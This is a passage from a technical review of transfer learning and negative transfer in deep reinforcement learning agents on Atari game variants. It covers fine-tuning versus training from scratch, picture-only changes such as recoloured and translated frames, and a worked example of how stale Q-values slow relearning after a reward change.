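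Regularization may help by keeping the network able to learn, but this looks unlikely for dropout. Park and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random labels, and reshuffled the labels for each new task. The network gradually got worse at learning the new labels, and higher dropout rates made the decline steeper. They argue that dropout in effect trains many smaller networks inside the large one, each of which loses its ability to learn. They got better results from a modified method that drops positive and negative signals at different rates. It sped up a DQN on a set of 17 Atari games, but they trained each agent on a single game and did not test transfer.

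The ℓ2 penalty has a better record on this point, at least in combination with other methods. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes DQNs that were trained on an image-classification task recast as a game and tested during training on how well they could learn a new "probe" task. Networks with no protection soon did no better on the probe than random guessing. The researchers combined a penalty of 10⁻⁶ with layer normalization, which keeps the signals in each layer within a standard range, and a loss that treats value prediction as a choice among categories. Some of these networks learned the probe task better than they had at the start, which is positive transfer. But the penalty was a hundredth of the strength used on Atari, and because it was combined with two other methods, the result does not show what it would achieve alone.

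Changes in a game's behaviour are closer to what the Atari switches do. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained DQNs in two small grid worlds, one with a taxi and one with a cliff edge, and measured how much value the agents' choices lost when the environment shifted. An ℓ2 penalty reduced this loss. Their theory splits the loss into a part caused by the shift and a part caused by learning from a limited number of games. They expect the penalty to reduce the second part by limiting how complicated the learned values can be. On this account, a regularized DQN might do better on a new Freeway road partly because it had learned the old one less haphazardly. The agents did no further training after the shift, so the experiment provides evidence about zero-shot scores but not about the speed of relearning.

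Weight penalties also don't always help, even on a single task. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023) applied weight decay, a close relative of the ℓ2 penalty, to the Q-network of an agent that controls simulated robots. Weight decay worked well on one standard set of tasks and poorly on another. A penalty strength tuned on Freeway could easily be wrong for a game with different demands, which may explain the small gain on HERO m2d0.

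In a plain DQN, the features for different states tend to become more alike as training goes on. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) shapes the features more directly by adding a penalty that pushes them apart, then trains a linear learner on the finished features. That learner succeeded with the new features but failed on all five tasks with only the raw state. This is good evidence that a penalty during the first training can leave reusable features behind. The method needed careful tuning, though, because many combinations of settings worked badly on a spacecraft-landing task.

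The term "L2" can also refer to a penalty with nearly the opposite purpose. Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, trained DQNs on sequences of game variants, such as a Flappy Bird game whose gaps get narrower with each task. Their L2 method penalises the distance between the current weights and those from earlier tasks, λ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)², so it protects whatever specialization the network already has. The 2018 penalty instead pulls every weight towards zero. In Flappy Bird, the 2026 method reduced forgetting but led to worse scores overall. In a game about catching fruit that falls faster with each task, the agent forgot less of the early tasks but struggled with the last three. In five dungeon rooms, the method roughly matched the plain DQN in three and fell well behind in the two where the agent sees only part of the room, with average returns of 0.29 and 0.32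 against 0.45 and 0.46.

Preserving old Q-values worked much better there than preserving old weights. Poole and colleagues stored Q-values for a sample of earlier screens, kept refreshing them during training, and penalised the network when its predictions moved away from them. This agent averaged between 0.87 and 0.94 in all five rooms. The method may have interfered less with new learning because the weights could change freely as long as the predictions for those screens stayed close to the stored values. However, these averages combine old and new tasks, and the study has no agent trained from scratch on each variant, so the results don't establish whether the network learned a new room faster than an untrained one would have.

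## All 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway

Nine targets are too few to tell how common negative transfer is. Rusu and colleagues tested every variant of the three best-selling games from the 2018 study: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. They fine-tuned agents without dropout or a weight penalty. After 10 million frames on the target, the fine-tuned agent outscored the agent trained from scratch on 67 of the 69 non-default variants.

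### How the designers built the variants

The games' designers made the variants by combining a few separate changes, which Rusu and colleagues call factors.

| Game | Factors | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Wider cannon; moving shields; zigzagging bombs; faster bombs; invisible aliens | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 |
| Breakout | Narrower paddle; rules (standard, Timed or Breakthru); extras (none, steering the ball, catching the ball or hidden bricks) | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 |
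| Freeway | Harsher collisions; four densities of traffic; random vehicle speeds | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 |

The variants cover every combination of changes, so each one with invisible aliens has a counterpart that differs only in having visible aliens. Researchers can compare these pairs to estimate the effect of a single change and to test whether it depends on the other changes. The nine target variants used in 2018 were too scattered across the combinations for such comparisons.

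### The experiment

The agent, Rainbow-IQN, adds several improvements to the DQN. It replays surprising experiences more often. It adds up the actual rewards from three steps before relying on its own prediction of later rewards, so a reward affects the Q-values of earlier states sooner. It also predicts a range of possible future rewards for each action, while a DQN predicts only the average.

Rusu and colleagues trained an expert agent from scratch on each variant for 200 million frames. They then fine-tuned the default game's expert on every other variant for 10 million frames. They compared its score after fine-tuning with its zero-shot score and with the score of an agent trained from scratch for 10 million frames.

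They also tuned the training settings separately for each variant. For fine-tuning, they tried each combination of six learning rates and three limits on update size with two random seeds, which makes 36 runs per variant. They report the average of the best three.

### Where fine-tuning helped and where it failed

The table shows nine of the 69 targets, including both on which the warm start lost.

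| Target | Zero-shot | Warm start, 10M | From scratch, 10M | Expert, 200M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders m0d1 (wider cannon) | 105.9 | 1,499.3 | 315.3 | 1,939.0 |
| Space Invaders m15d1 (all five changes) | 15.5 | 204.8 | 60.9 | 600.0 |
| Breakout m12d0 (hidden bricks) | 22.0 | 70.0 | 6.1 | 247.0 |
| Breakout m16d0 (Timed) | 116.9 | 112.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Breakout m28d1 (Timed, hidden bricks, narrower paddle) | 35.3 | 67.7 | 74.8 | 63.2 |
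| Breakout m32d0 (Breakthru) | 316.5 | 385.4 | 202.9 | 386.3 |
| Freeway m2d0 (thicker traffic) | 0.10 | 11.14 | 4.98 | 27.13 |
| Freeway m2d1 (thicker traffic, harsher collisions) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 27.34 |
| Freeway m3d1 (thickest traffic, harsher collisions) | 0.01 | 23.86 | 8.16 | 32.88 |

A low zero-shot score was a poor predictor of how fast an agent would relearn. On 44 of the 69 targets, the default expert scored lower zero-shot than an agent trained from scratch for 10 million frames. After fine-tuning, it outscored the from-scratch agent on 42 of those 44. In Space Invaders, for example, widening the cannon cut the expert's score by 95%, but after fine-tuning it scored nearly five times as much as the from-scratch agent.

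The way training began may have contributed to this. Each agent collected 500,000 experiences before its first update, a fifth of the decisions it could make in 10 million frames. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over the first 100,000 experiences. After that, the warm-started agent followed its old policy almost entirely, so it began learning from a buffer of mostly fairly competent play. The from-scratch agent filled most of its buffer by following a randomly initialised network that had not yet been trained.

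An old policy that never scores gives no such advantage, which fits the failure on Freeway m2d1, the introduction's example of negative transfer. The default expert made roughly 0.003 crossings per game there, a rate that would earn about three points in 10 million frames. But it started only slightly better on m3d1 and still reached 23.86 crossings, so scarce rewards may not be the whole explanation. One or two lucky crossings early in training could account for the difference between the two variants.

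Bad luck in the fine-tuning runs probably didn't cause the failure, because the 0.00 is the average of the best three of 36 runs with various learning rates. But if all 36 started from the same source agent, a quirk of that agent could be responsible.

The loss on Breakout m28d1 is less convincing. The warm-started agent trailed by 7 points, but both agents outscored the expert, which had trained on the variant for 200 million frames, twenty times as many as they had. Since the expert scored lower despite the extra training, the 7-point gap may be due mostly to the choice of settings.

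Neither failure suggests that the network was tied to the old reward. The reward in Freeway never changes, and the expert trained directly on m2d1 made 27.34 crossings, so the variant can be learned.

### When two changes interact

Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to find out which factors matter. This method compares the spread of average scores across variants with the spread among three agents trained on the same variant, which comes from chance and the agents' settings. If the first spread is much larger, the variants themselves probably make a difference. The ratio of the two spreads is called F, and it is close to 1 for a factor that has no effect.

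For the Freeway experts, traffic density has an F of 454 and random speeds an F of 91. Harsher collisions have an F of only 1.4, which is consistent with no effect, but they do slow learning at first. After 10 million frames of training from scratch, agents made 23.3 crossings on the default and 16.9 with harsher collisions, and the difference was gone after 200 million frames.

The analysis also tests for interactions, where the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. Experts made 33.1 crossings on default Freeway, 33.0 with the thickest traffic and 33.3 with random speeds. If the two effects added up, experts facing both changes would make about 33.2 crossings, but they made only 28.7. Experts can handle dense traffic at steady speeds or a few cars at unpredictable speeds, but the combination leaves few safe gaps.

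The failure on Freeway m2d1 also comes from an interaction between two changes, thicker traffic and harsher collisions. The fine-tuned agent made 11.1 crossings with thicker traffic alone, 33.3 with harsher collisions alone (as many as on the default), and none with both. In the other traffic settings, harsher collisions reduced its crossings by about three at most. Testing each change separately would have given no reason to expect negative transfer from the pair.

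Interactions were statistically significant in all three games, both for the experts and for zero-shot scores, and Rusu and colleagues attribute the limited success of transfer to variants with several changes to them. The interactions are partly an artefact of measuring in points, because a score that is already low can fall by only a few points. In Space Invaders, faster bombs cut the default expert's zero-shot score by 1,908 points, from 2,168 to 260. If the cannon was already wide, they cut it by only 89 points, from 106 to 17. This difference counts as a strong interaction in the analysis, but faster bombs removed 88% of the score with the normal cannon and 84% with the wide one, so the proportional effect hardly changed.

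The F values are also likely to be too high. Each variant's three scores come from the best three of 64 expert runs, and the best runs in a large group tend to have similar scores. This reduces the spread within each variant, which is the denominator of F. Effects as large as those of traffic density would probably still appear in a more representative sample, but the small ones are less certain.

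### Timed Breakout and Breakthru

In Timed Breakout, the player must clear one wall of bricks as fast as possible. On four of its eight variants, the default Breakout expert, with no further training, scored higher than experts trained on those variants for 200 million frames. This comparison exaggerates the transfer because the variant experts were weak. On five of the eight variants, they scored lower than agents trained from scratch for only 10 million frames.

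Rusu and colleagues found these low scores surprising, because the ball and bricks behave exactly as in the standard game and the main visible difference is a clock in place of the score. After 10 million frames of training from scratch, however, agents scored between 5 and 15 points on all eight variants with standard rules, and between 70 and 92 on all eight Timed ones. A clock on the screen is unlikely to explain this gap. More likely, the emulator counts points differently in Timed Breakout, which would change the reward too. If so, the new reward did little harm, since the warm start beat training from scratch on seven of the eight Timed variants.

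In Breakthru, the ball goes through the bricks instead of bouncing off them, and it gathers speed as it does, so a single hit can earn many points. The default expert's Q-values must therefore be badly wrong, but its ranking of actions can remain useful because the player still has to get the paddle under the ball. Across the eight variants, its zero-shot scores were 51% to 82% of the experts' scores. Fine-tuning raised them to 83% to 103%, while agents trained from scratch for the same amount of time reached 26% to 53%.

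### What the agents reused

These comparisons transfer the whole network, so they cannot show whether any benefit comes from its features or its learned behavior. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the two in the same three games. The researchers trained a Rainbow agent on each default game for 200 million frames, froze its features, and had it learn the values for other modes from scratch. With 15 runs per mode and 10 million frames of training, this agent generally learned faster than one that started from random weights. An agent with frozen random features mostly failed to learn.

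Farebrother and colleagues had attributed their gain on Freeway to the old network's tendency to move up. An agent that relearns its values loses that tendency, but it still did better in heavy traffic than an agent trained from scratch. Rainbow's features therefore included reusable information about the road, though a plain DQN's features may be less useful.

The choice of source also matters. Rusu and colleagues tested experts on each other's variants without further training, and the default expert was often not the best source. On the Space Invaders variant with fast bombs and moving shields, the default expert scored 90 points, while an expert trained with those changes plus zigzagging bombs scored 1,082. That expert also scored 814 on the default game, whereas the default expert scored only 136 on the variant with all three changes. None of these changes affects what earns points.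 An agent trained on a harder variant has probably met most of what the easier variants require, and the reverse is less often true.

### Why the results look better than in 2018

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. After 10 million frames, the fine-tuned plain DQN in the 2018 study trailed the one trained from scratch on three of nine targets, two in HERO and one in Breakout. Rusu and colleagues did not test HERO, so of these three they re-examined only the Breakout target, m12d0, where they found the opposite result. Their warm-started Rainbow-IQN improved from 22 to 70 points, while the agent trained from scratch reached 6.

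HERO's absence probably explains most of the difference. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes new maps from new modes, which change a game's objectives, opponents, difficulty or rules, and gives Atari mode transfer as its example of new modes. By that definition, HERO's "modes" are new maps, because they start the player in different mazes. No variant of the other three games does anything similar. The 67 successes therefore support Machado and colleagues' expectation that negative transfer is less likely between variants, but only for games whose layout stays the same.

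The reversal on Breakout needs another explanation, and the search for settings is a good candidate. The lowest learning rate in the search was 10⁻⁷, which barely changes the weights. If a higher rate ruined the old policy on some variant, the search could pick a lower one and keep most of the zero-shot score. The plain DQN had no such protection when its Breakout score fell early in fine-tuning. Among the 69 targets, the fine-tuned Rainbow-IQN ended below its zero-shot score only twice, both times by about 5 points in Timed Breakout.

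The search may also have put the from-scratch agents at a disadvantage. The fine-tuning search stopped at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, while the search for the 200-million-frame experts went up to 10⁻³. Rusu and colleagues describe the from-scratch runs as fine-tuning from random weights, which suggests they used the lower range too. Random weights have to change more during training, so a higher rate might have worked better for them.

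Reporting only the best three runs makes both agents look better, so it does not obviously favour the warm start, but it hides how often runs fail. If fine-tuning ruins one run in five, the failures will show up in an average over all five seeds, as in the 2018 study, but not in an average of the best three runs out of 36.

The agent also differed, and the experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the settings. Replaying surprising experiences more often should help on a new variant, where the biggest surprises come from outdated Q-values. The training method may also have had some of the same effect as regularization. Rusu and colleagues avoided the optimizers common in this field, which can take overly large steps, and limited the size of each update to keep the weights from growing. They suspected that a network closer to its random starting point adapts more easily.

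If long training makes a network harder to reuse, the length of the source training cannot explain the better results, because the study's source agents trained for 200 million frames, four times as long as those from 2018. The study compares fine-tuned and from-scratch agents only at 10 million frames, so the from-scratch agents might have overtaken the fine-tuned ones with more training on the target.

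### Two studies of mode changes from 2024

In *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer*, Saadat and Zhao (2024) moved agents from single-player to two-player versions of nine Atari games, one of which has both a competitive and a cooperative two-player version. They used prioritized replay and a double DQN, which corrects the DQN's tendency to overestimate values. The network's input was the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. After 10 million steps of single-player training, they froze the first two layers and trained the rest for 20,000 two-player games.

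The warm-started agents clearly outperformed those trained from scratch in Double Dunk, Space Invaders and Tennis, and Saadat and Zhao conclude that transfer was at least as good in every game. In Pong, however, the warm-started agent was slightly behind over the last 100 games, by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Warm-started training took 27% less time on average because the frozen layers needed no updates.

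The scores in the competitive games are hard to interpret, however, because each agent played against a recent copy of itself. A stronger agent faced a stronger opponent, so two agents of very different skill could both score roughly the same as their opponents. Matches between the warm-started and from-scratch agents would have been a better test.

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dreamer, an existing agent that practises inside a world model, a network that learns to predict the game. For a new variant, the method first adjusts only a small set of numbers that describe how the variant differs from earlier ones. If the model's predictions are still poor, the method adds new variables to the model and retrains more of it.

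They tested it on sequences of four randomly chosen combinations of mode and difficulty in Alien, Bank Heist, Crazy Climber, Gopher and Pong. It had the highest average score in all five games. In Alien it averaged 1,587 points, compared with 1,010 for the ordinary Dreamer, while in Pong the two were close, at 19.6 and 18.0. These scores compare methods of adaptation only with each other, so they do not show whether any of the methods learned a new variant faster than an untrained agent would have.

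## Changing only the picture

Thicker traffic and faster bombs change what follows from each action, so the old Q-values are wrong on the new variant. If only the colours or the background change, the old values remain correct. Suppose someone repaints a game but leaves its controls, physics and points alone, and suppose each new screen s′ still shows exactly one old situation, h(s′). The best possible Q-values in the two games then satisfy:

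Q_new(s′, a) = Q_old(h(s′), a)

An agent that could compute h, which turns each new screen back into the old one, could keep using its old network as it is. If the agent relearns slowly instead, the cause must be its perception (how its layers turn pixels into features) or some general difficulty with retraining, because the reward and the game's behaviour are unchanged.

The equation fails if the new picture leaves out something the player needs, as in the variants of Breakout with hidden bricks and Space Invaders with invisible aliens. The experiments below mostly add or recolour things.

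### Shapes added to Breakout

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, made four altered versions of Breakout. The first has a brick-sized rectangle at a fixed place in the background. The second has a square that moves between three places every 1,000 steps. The third has green lines across the background, and the fourth has diagonal lines on the left side of the background. The ball, the paddle and the scoring work as before, though the green lines hide part of the ball in some frames. An agent that scored over 400 points on ordinary Breakout scored at most 3 on the altered versions.

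They then trained agents on each altered game for 60 million frames, from scratch and with four ways of reusing the old network.

| Scheme | First three convolutional layers | Later hidden layers | Output layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Old weights, trained further | Old weights, trained further | Old weights, trained further |
| Random output | Old weights, trained further | Old weights, trained further | Random weights |
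| Partial fine-tuning | Old weights, frozen | Old weights, trained further | Old weights, trained further |
| Partial random | Old weights, frozen | Random weights | Random weights |

None of the schemes took fewer frames than training from scratch, and some took more. With the fixed rectangle, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the warm-started ones struggled to pass 200 and varied widely from run to run. One extra rectangle was therefore enough to cause negative transfer, although each curve averages only three runs.

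Gamrian and Goldberg used A3C rather than a DQN. A3C is an actor-critic method, in which one output gives a probability for each action and another estimates the value of the current state. It has no replay buffer, and it explores by drawing actions from these probabilities. After long training, they may be so close to 0 or 1 that the agent hardly tries anything new. A DQN that restarts with ε at 1 doesn't have this problem. But too little exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the scheme with random output layers, which starts with fairly even probabilities, did not help either.

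The type of agent may matter in other ways, since Halvagal and colleagues found that a network's learning objective affects which differences between inputs it learns to ignore. The Breakout result shows that changing the picture can cause negative transfer in a deep reinforcement learning agent, but it doesn't show how often this would happen to a DQN.

Gamrian and Goldberg also don't report restarting training on ordinary Breakout, so some of the slowness could come from retraining itself. Retraining probably doesn't explain all of it, because some of the added shapes interfered more than others, and the choice of shape shouldn't matter if retraining were the only problem.

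### Translating the new picture into the old one

Gamrian and Goldberg next trained a separate network to redraw each frame of an altered game as a frame of ordinary Breakout, which amounts to learning the function h. The original agent then played from the redrawn frames without further training.

The training data were two collections of frames, one from each game, gathered by an untrained agent. Frames from one game did not have to be matched with counterparts in the other. A discriminator network learns to distinguish real Breakout frames from those produced by the redrawing network, or generator, which is trained to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real. With this training alone, the generator could produce any convincing Breakout frame, whatever the input. A second generator therefore translates the output back, and both generators are penalised if the result differs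 from the original frame.

| Altered game | Old agent, altered frames | Old agent, translated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The same agent scored 302 on ordinary Breakout. Its weights were identical in both columns, so it still had the skill of returning the ball, and only the input was unfamiliar. An agent can therefore score near zero on a new variant without having lost any of its skill.

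The exact scores somewhat overstate the agent's performance. Each comes from a single test game, and Gamrian and Goldberg saved several versions of the translator during training and picked the one with which the agent scored highest. This does little to weaken the conclusion, because an agent that couldn't play wouldn't score 300 points with even the luckiest choice of translator. The agent also scored this well even though the translations often added or removed bricks and sometimes left out the ball.

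A low score with translated frames would be harder to interpret. When Gamrian and Goldberg compared two translation methods on the version with the fixed rectangle, the agent scored 399 with one and 26 with the other. Someone who tried only the second method might have concluded that the skill did not carry over.

If the skill was intact, fine-tuning may have been slow to recover it because the updates damaged it. At first the unfamiliar shape produces wrong features, which lead to bad actions and large errors. The updates then change every trainable layer, including later ones that already worked. By the time the early layers have learned to ignore the rectangle, the later ones may have lost part of the skill. Freezing the later layers and training only the early ones could test this. The two schemes with frozen layers instead trained the later layers and froze the early ones, which most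 needed to change.

#### A harder case: Road Fighter

Gamrian and Goldberg also tried translation on Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game whose levels share rules but differ in background and road width. The later levels are also harder, so more than the picture changes. An agent that scored over 10,000 points on level 1 scored 0 on each of the other three levels. With translated frames, it scored 5,350 on levels 2 and 3, and 2,050 on level 4.

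The translator caused some of the shortfall. It drew coloured bonus cars, worth 1,000 points each, as ordinary red ones, so the agent avoided them. It left out other cars, and the agent crashed into them. But level 4 also has sudden bends that level 1 lacks, and the agent probably needed new skills to handle them.

The researchers then recorded the translated agent playing five games on each level. They trained a new network, with random initial weights, to imitate those games before it learned from the score. On level 2 this network passed 10,000 points after 38.6 million frames, compared with 159 million when trained from scratch. On level 4 it needed 13.4 million instead of 111 million. These figures exclude the more than 100 million frames of training on level 1. Still, the old skill sped up learning considerably, even though the researchers copied none of the old weights.

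### Altered versions of Pong

Fine-tuning had worked much better in an earlier experiment. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, altered the picture in Pong by adding a fixed pattern of noise, making the background black or white, shrinking and shifting the image, or flipping it horizontally, vertically or both ways. The flips affect only the picture, so in the vertically flipped game the joystick movement that used to send the paddle up the screen sends it down. Each new screen still corresponds to one old screen and has the same Q-values.

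These agents also used A3C. The table gives the area under each learning curve as a percentage of the area for an agent trained from scratch, so 100% corresponds to an area ratio of zero.

| Agent on the new version of Pong | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Old network, only the output layer trained | 35% | 7% |
| Old network, all layers trained | 181% | 160% |
| New network connected to a frozen random one | 134% | 131% |
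| New network connected to the frozen old one | 209% | 169% |

Gamrian and Goldberg describe their Breakout failures as consistent with this study, but that is true only of the first row. Fine-tuning the whole network failed in Breakout but clearly helped in Pong. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Pong scores can be negative, which can distort a ratio of areas, but the gap between the first two rows is very large.

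How the researchers chose their runs may explain some of the disagreement. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues report the best three of 25 runs, which differed in learning rate and other settings, while Gamrian and Goldberg averaged three runs and list one set of settings. Reporting the best runs may have favoured settings that suit fine-tuning and hidden failed runs, as in the study of 72 variants. The games and the alterations also differed, and nobody has run both sets of variants with the same method.

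The last row is the "progressive network" of the title. It keeps the old network frozen and adds a new one that starts with random weights, whose layers also take the old network's features as input. The third row controls for the extra size by using an untrained frozen network. This still raised the mean by 34 points, about a third of the progressive network's 109-point gain, so not all of that gain comes from what the old network had learned.

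#### Which layers had to change

Because the old network stays frozen, one can measure how strongly the agent's choices depend on old and new features at each layer. The pattern differed from one alteration to another:

- **Noise:** The agent learned some new features in the first layer, probably because the old ones did not tolerate noise. An agent that had first learned the noisy game could reuse all its visual features on the clean one.
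- **Shrinking:** The agent reused the first layer's features but learned new ones in the second.
- **Horizontal flip:** The agent reused the features of both convolutional layers, but had to relearn most of the fully connected layer above them.

The noise result helps explain why training only the output layer worked so badly. The output layer can't repair features that go wrong at the first step.

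The horizontal flip suggests that changing only the picture can affect more than perception. The convolutional layers could still detect the ball and the paddle, but the next layer had learned what to do in Pong when these appeared at particular places on the screen. A translator could restore the agent's skill by flipping the picture back, whereas fine-tuning has to retrain that layer, so the network can have difficulty reusing a skill that is still intact.

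### Recoloured and simplified games in HackAtari

Atari's own switches mix changes in the picture with changes in behaviour. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *HackAtari* by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, one group of memory cells holds the cars' colours and another controls their movement. Setting the colour cells to zero turns every car black without changing how the cars move.

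Agents trained on ordinary Freeway with PPO, another actor-critic method, made 31.4 crossings there and 24.6 when the cars were black. Agents trained with black cars from the beginning made 32.7, so the recoloured game is no harder to learn.

The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of at least 33 games, and Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 of these variations, across 17 games. The agents were a DQN, three related algorithms (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method with a larger network. Nearly all had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and none had trained on the variations. The table gives scores before and after changes to colour only.

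| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with object masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 278 |
| Freeway, black cars | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 33 |
| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 7,958 → 7,850 |

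The DQN also did badly, so sensitivity to the picture is evidently not limited to actor-critic agents. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet over a river, random play scored 1,476 with the new colours, more than three times the DQN's score. A DQN's input is greyscale, so new colours appear in it only as changes in brightness.

Recolouring the bricks in Breakout made little difference to the DQN, but recolouring the paddle and ball severely hurt its performance. This fits the translation experiment, where the old agent scored 300 points even though the translator garbled the bricks. An agent can return the ball without seeing the bricks accurately, as long as it can find the ball and its paddle.

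The agents in the last column received masks that show where each object is but not its colour, and they kept essentially their full scores. The recoloured games therefore remain just as playable for an agent whose input leaves out the colours. This result doesn't show that the DQN's own skill was intact, because these are different agents with less training.

#### The comparison with people

The human study included two of these colour changes. Volunteers averaged 8.4 points in ordinary Breakout and 10.3 with the red paddle and ball, and they also did slightly better in the recoloured Boxing. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because they always played the altered game last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, and no group kept playing the original for comparison. The volunteers were also far weaker than the agents at the original games, so their scores had less room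 to fall. But the DQN scored only 4 with the red paddle and ball, which was lower than the volunteers' average.

Most of the other variations simplify how the game behaves. When all the cars in Freeway stood still, the DQN's crossings fell from 27 to 0, while the volunteers' average rose from 18 to 36. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting ice floes, lining the floes up and stopping them cut the DQN's score from 5,431 to 198 and raised the volunteers' from 1,373 to 7,540. Among the agents that play from the screen, IMPALA lost the least on average, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variations in the human study.

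A version of Pong suggests how an agent can fail at an easier game. The computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In this version, the opponent stands still after each return, which makes the cue misleading, and the DQN's score fell from 19 to −15. The version is not hard, since PPO agents trained on it scored 18.1, slightly more than PPO scored on ordinary Pong.

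However, not every simplification makes a game easier for an agent. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey past monkeys that she can punch for points. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, the DQN's score dropped from 9,669 to 19. Agents trained on the original game score mostly by punching monkeys, which is impossible in this version. Even PPO agents trained directly on it scored 0 in the 2024 study. The DQN's drop shows that it had not learned to reach the joey, but it doesn't show that a small change confused it.

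#### Failing at first and relearning slowly

These drops don't measure how fast an agent would relearn. A DQN that scores −2 in Boxing with a red player might recover within a few hundred thousand frames, or it might do worse than an untrained network for millions of frames. In the study of 72 variants, low zero-shot scores poorly predicted what happened after fine-tuning.

HackAtari does report one warm start that helped. C51 failed to learn ordinary Freeway in 10 million steps when it had to choose an action on every frame. It learned the game when it trained for 7 million steps with stopped cars and then 3 million with normal traffic. The easier version mainly allowed the agent to discover that crossing the road earns points, so this is further evidence that a warm start helps when rewards are hard to find, but it doesn't test relearning after the picture changes.

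Later work has mostly tested agents without further training. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on 25 colour combinations in Breakout, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original games before testing them on HackAtari variations. Comparing a DQN fine-tuned on a purely recoloured Atari game with one trained from scratch would fill a gap.

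### Replacing the reward

HackAtari can also replace the reward without changing the picture or the game's behaviour, which Atari's switches cannot do. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues did this in Seaquest, a submarine game in which agents normally earn points by shooting. They had a language model write a reward for rescuing divers, and PPO agents learned from it. They do not report using the new reward to fine-tune an agent trained on the old one.

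There appear to be no published results of that kind from HackAtari or its successor. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, for instance to penalise punching in Kangaroo. A PPO agent can train for 100 million steps on one graphics processor in under an hour. Their experiments again test agents on altered games without further training, and they leave learning a sequence of tasks to future work. With this software, retraining the same DQN with and without a change of reward would take fairly little compute, and that comparison is the control needed to show a tie to the old reward.

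## Changing only the reward

When only the reward changes, the screen looks the same and actions still lead to the same states, but many of the agent's learned values become wrong. These values can be calculated by hand for a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 3 and steps left or right until it reaches cell 1 or cell 5, which ends the game. Reaching cell 5 earns one point, and reaching cell 1 earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

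Stepping right from cell 4 earns the point at once, so its Q-value is 1. Stepping right from the start earns it one move later, which makes 0.9. If the agent steps left from the start, its best plan is to turn round, and the point comes on the fourth move, for a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. Now move the point from the right end to the left end. The correct values change as follows:

| Cell and move | Point at the right end | Point at the left end |
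|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, left | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2, right | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Start, left | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Start, right | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Cell 4, left | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cell 4, right | 1 | 0 |

### How stale values support one another

Suppose a warm-started agent begins with the old values, always takes the move with the higher value, and learns with a step size of 0.1. In its first game, it steps right from the start cell. The training target for this move is 0.9 times the best value in cell 4, or 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is the move's current value. The error is zero, so the agent learns nothing from a step in the wrong direction. It then steps right into cell 5, receives no reward, and lowers that move's value from 1 to 0.9.

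After three such games (if the agent breaks a tie in the third by going right), the value of stepping right from cell 4 has dropped to 0.729, while the value of stepping right from the start has dropped only from 0.9 to 0.875. In the fourth game the agent walks to cell 4, where left now has the higher value, and turns back. At the start, right still has the higher value, so it returns to cell 4. It goes back and forth for 29 moves before it leaves at the right end.

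The two values fall slowly during this time because each depends on the other. The target for stepping right from the start is 0.9 times the value of stepping left from cell 4, whose own target is 0.9 times the value of stepping right from the start. Each value is only about 10% above its target, and a step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of that gap, so both fall by roughly 1% per update. The value of stepping right into cell 5 falls by 10% per update because the game ends there and its target includes no other prediction.

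In the fifth game, the agent moves left from the start for the first time. But in cell 2 the old values are 0 for left and 0.81 for right, so it turns back one step short of the new reward. The value of turning back shrinks with further updates but never reaches zero, so this agent would never find the new reward without some random moves.

An agent that starts with all values at zero doesn't have this problem. It breaks ties at random, so it ends half its games at the left end. The first time it gets there, the value of stepping left from cell 2 rises to 0.1. The next time it steps left from the start, the value of that move rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. This is far below the correct value of 0.9 but above zero, so from then on the agent walks straight to the left end.

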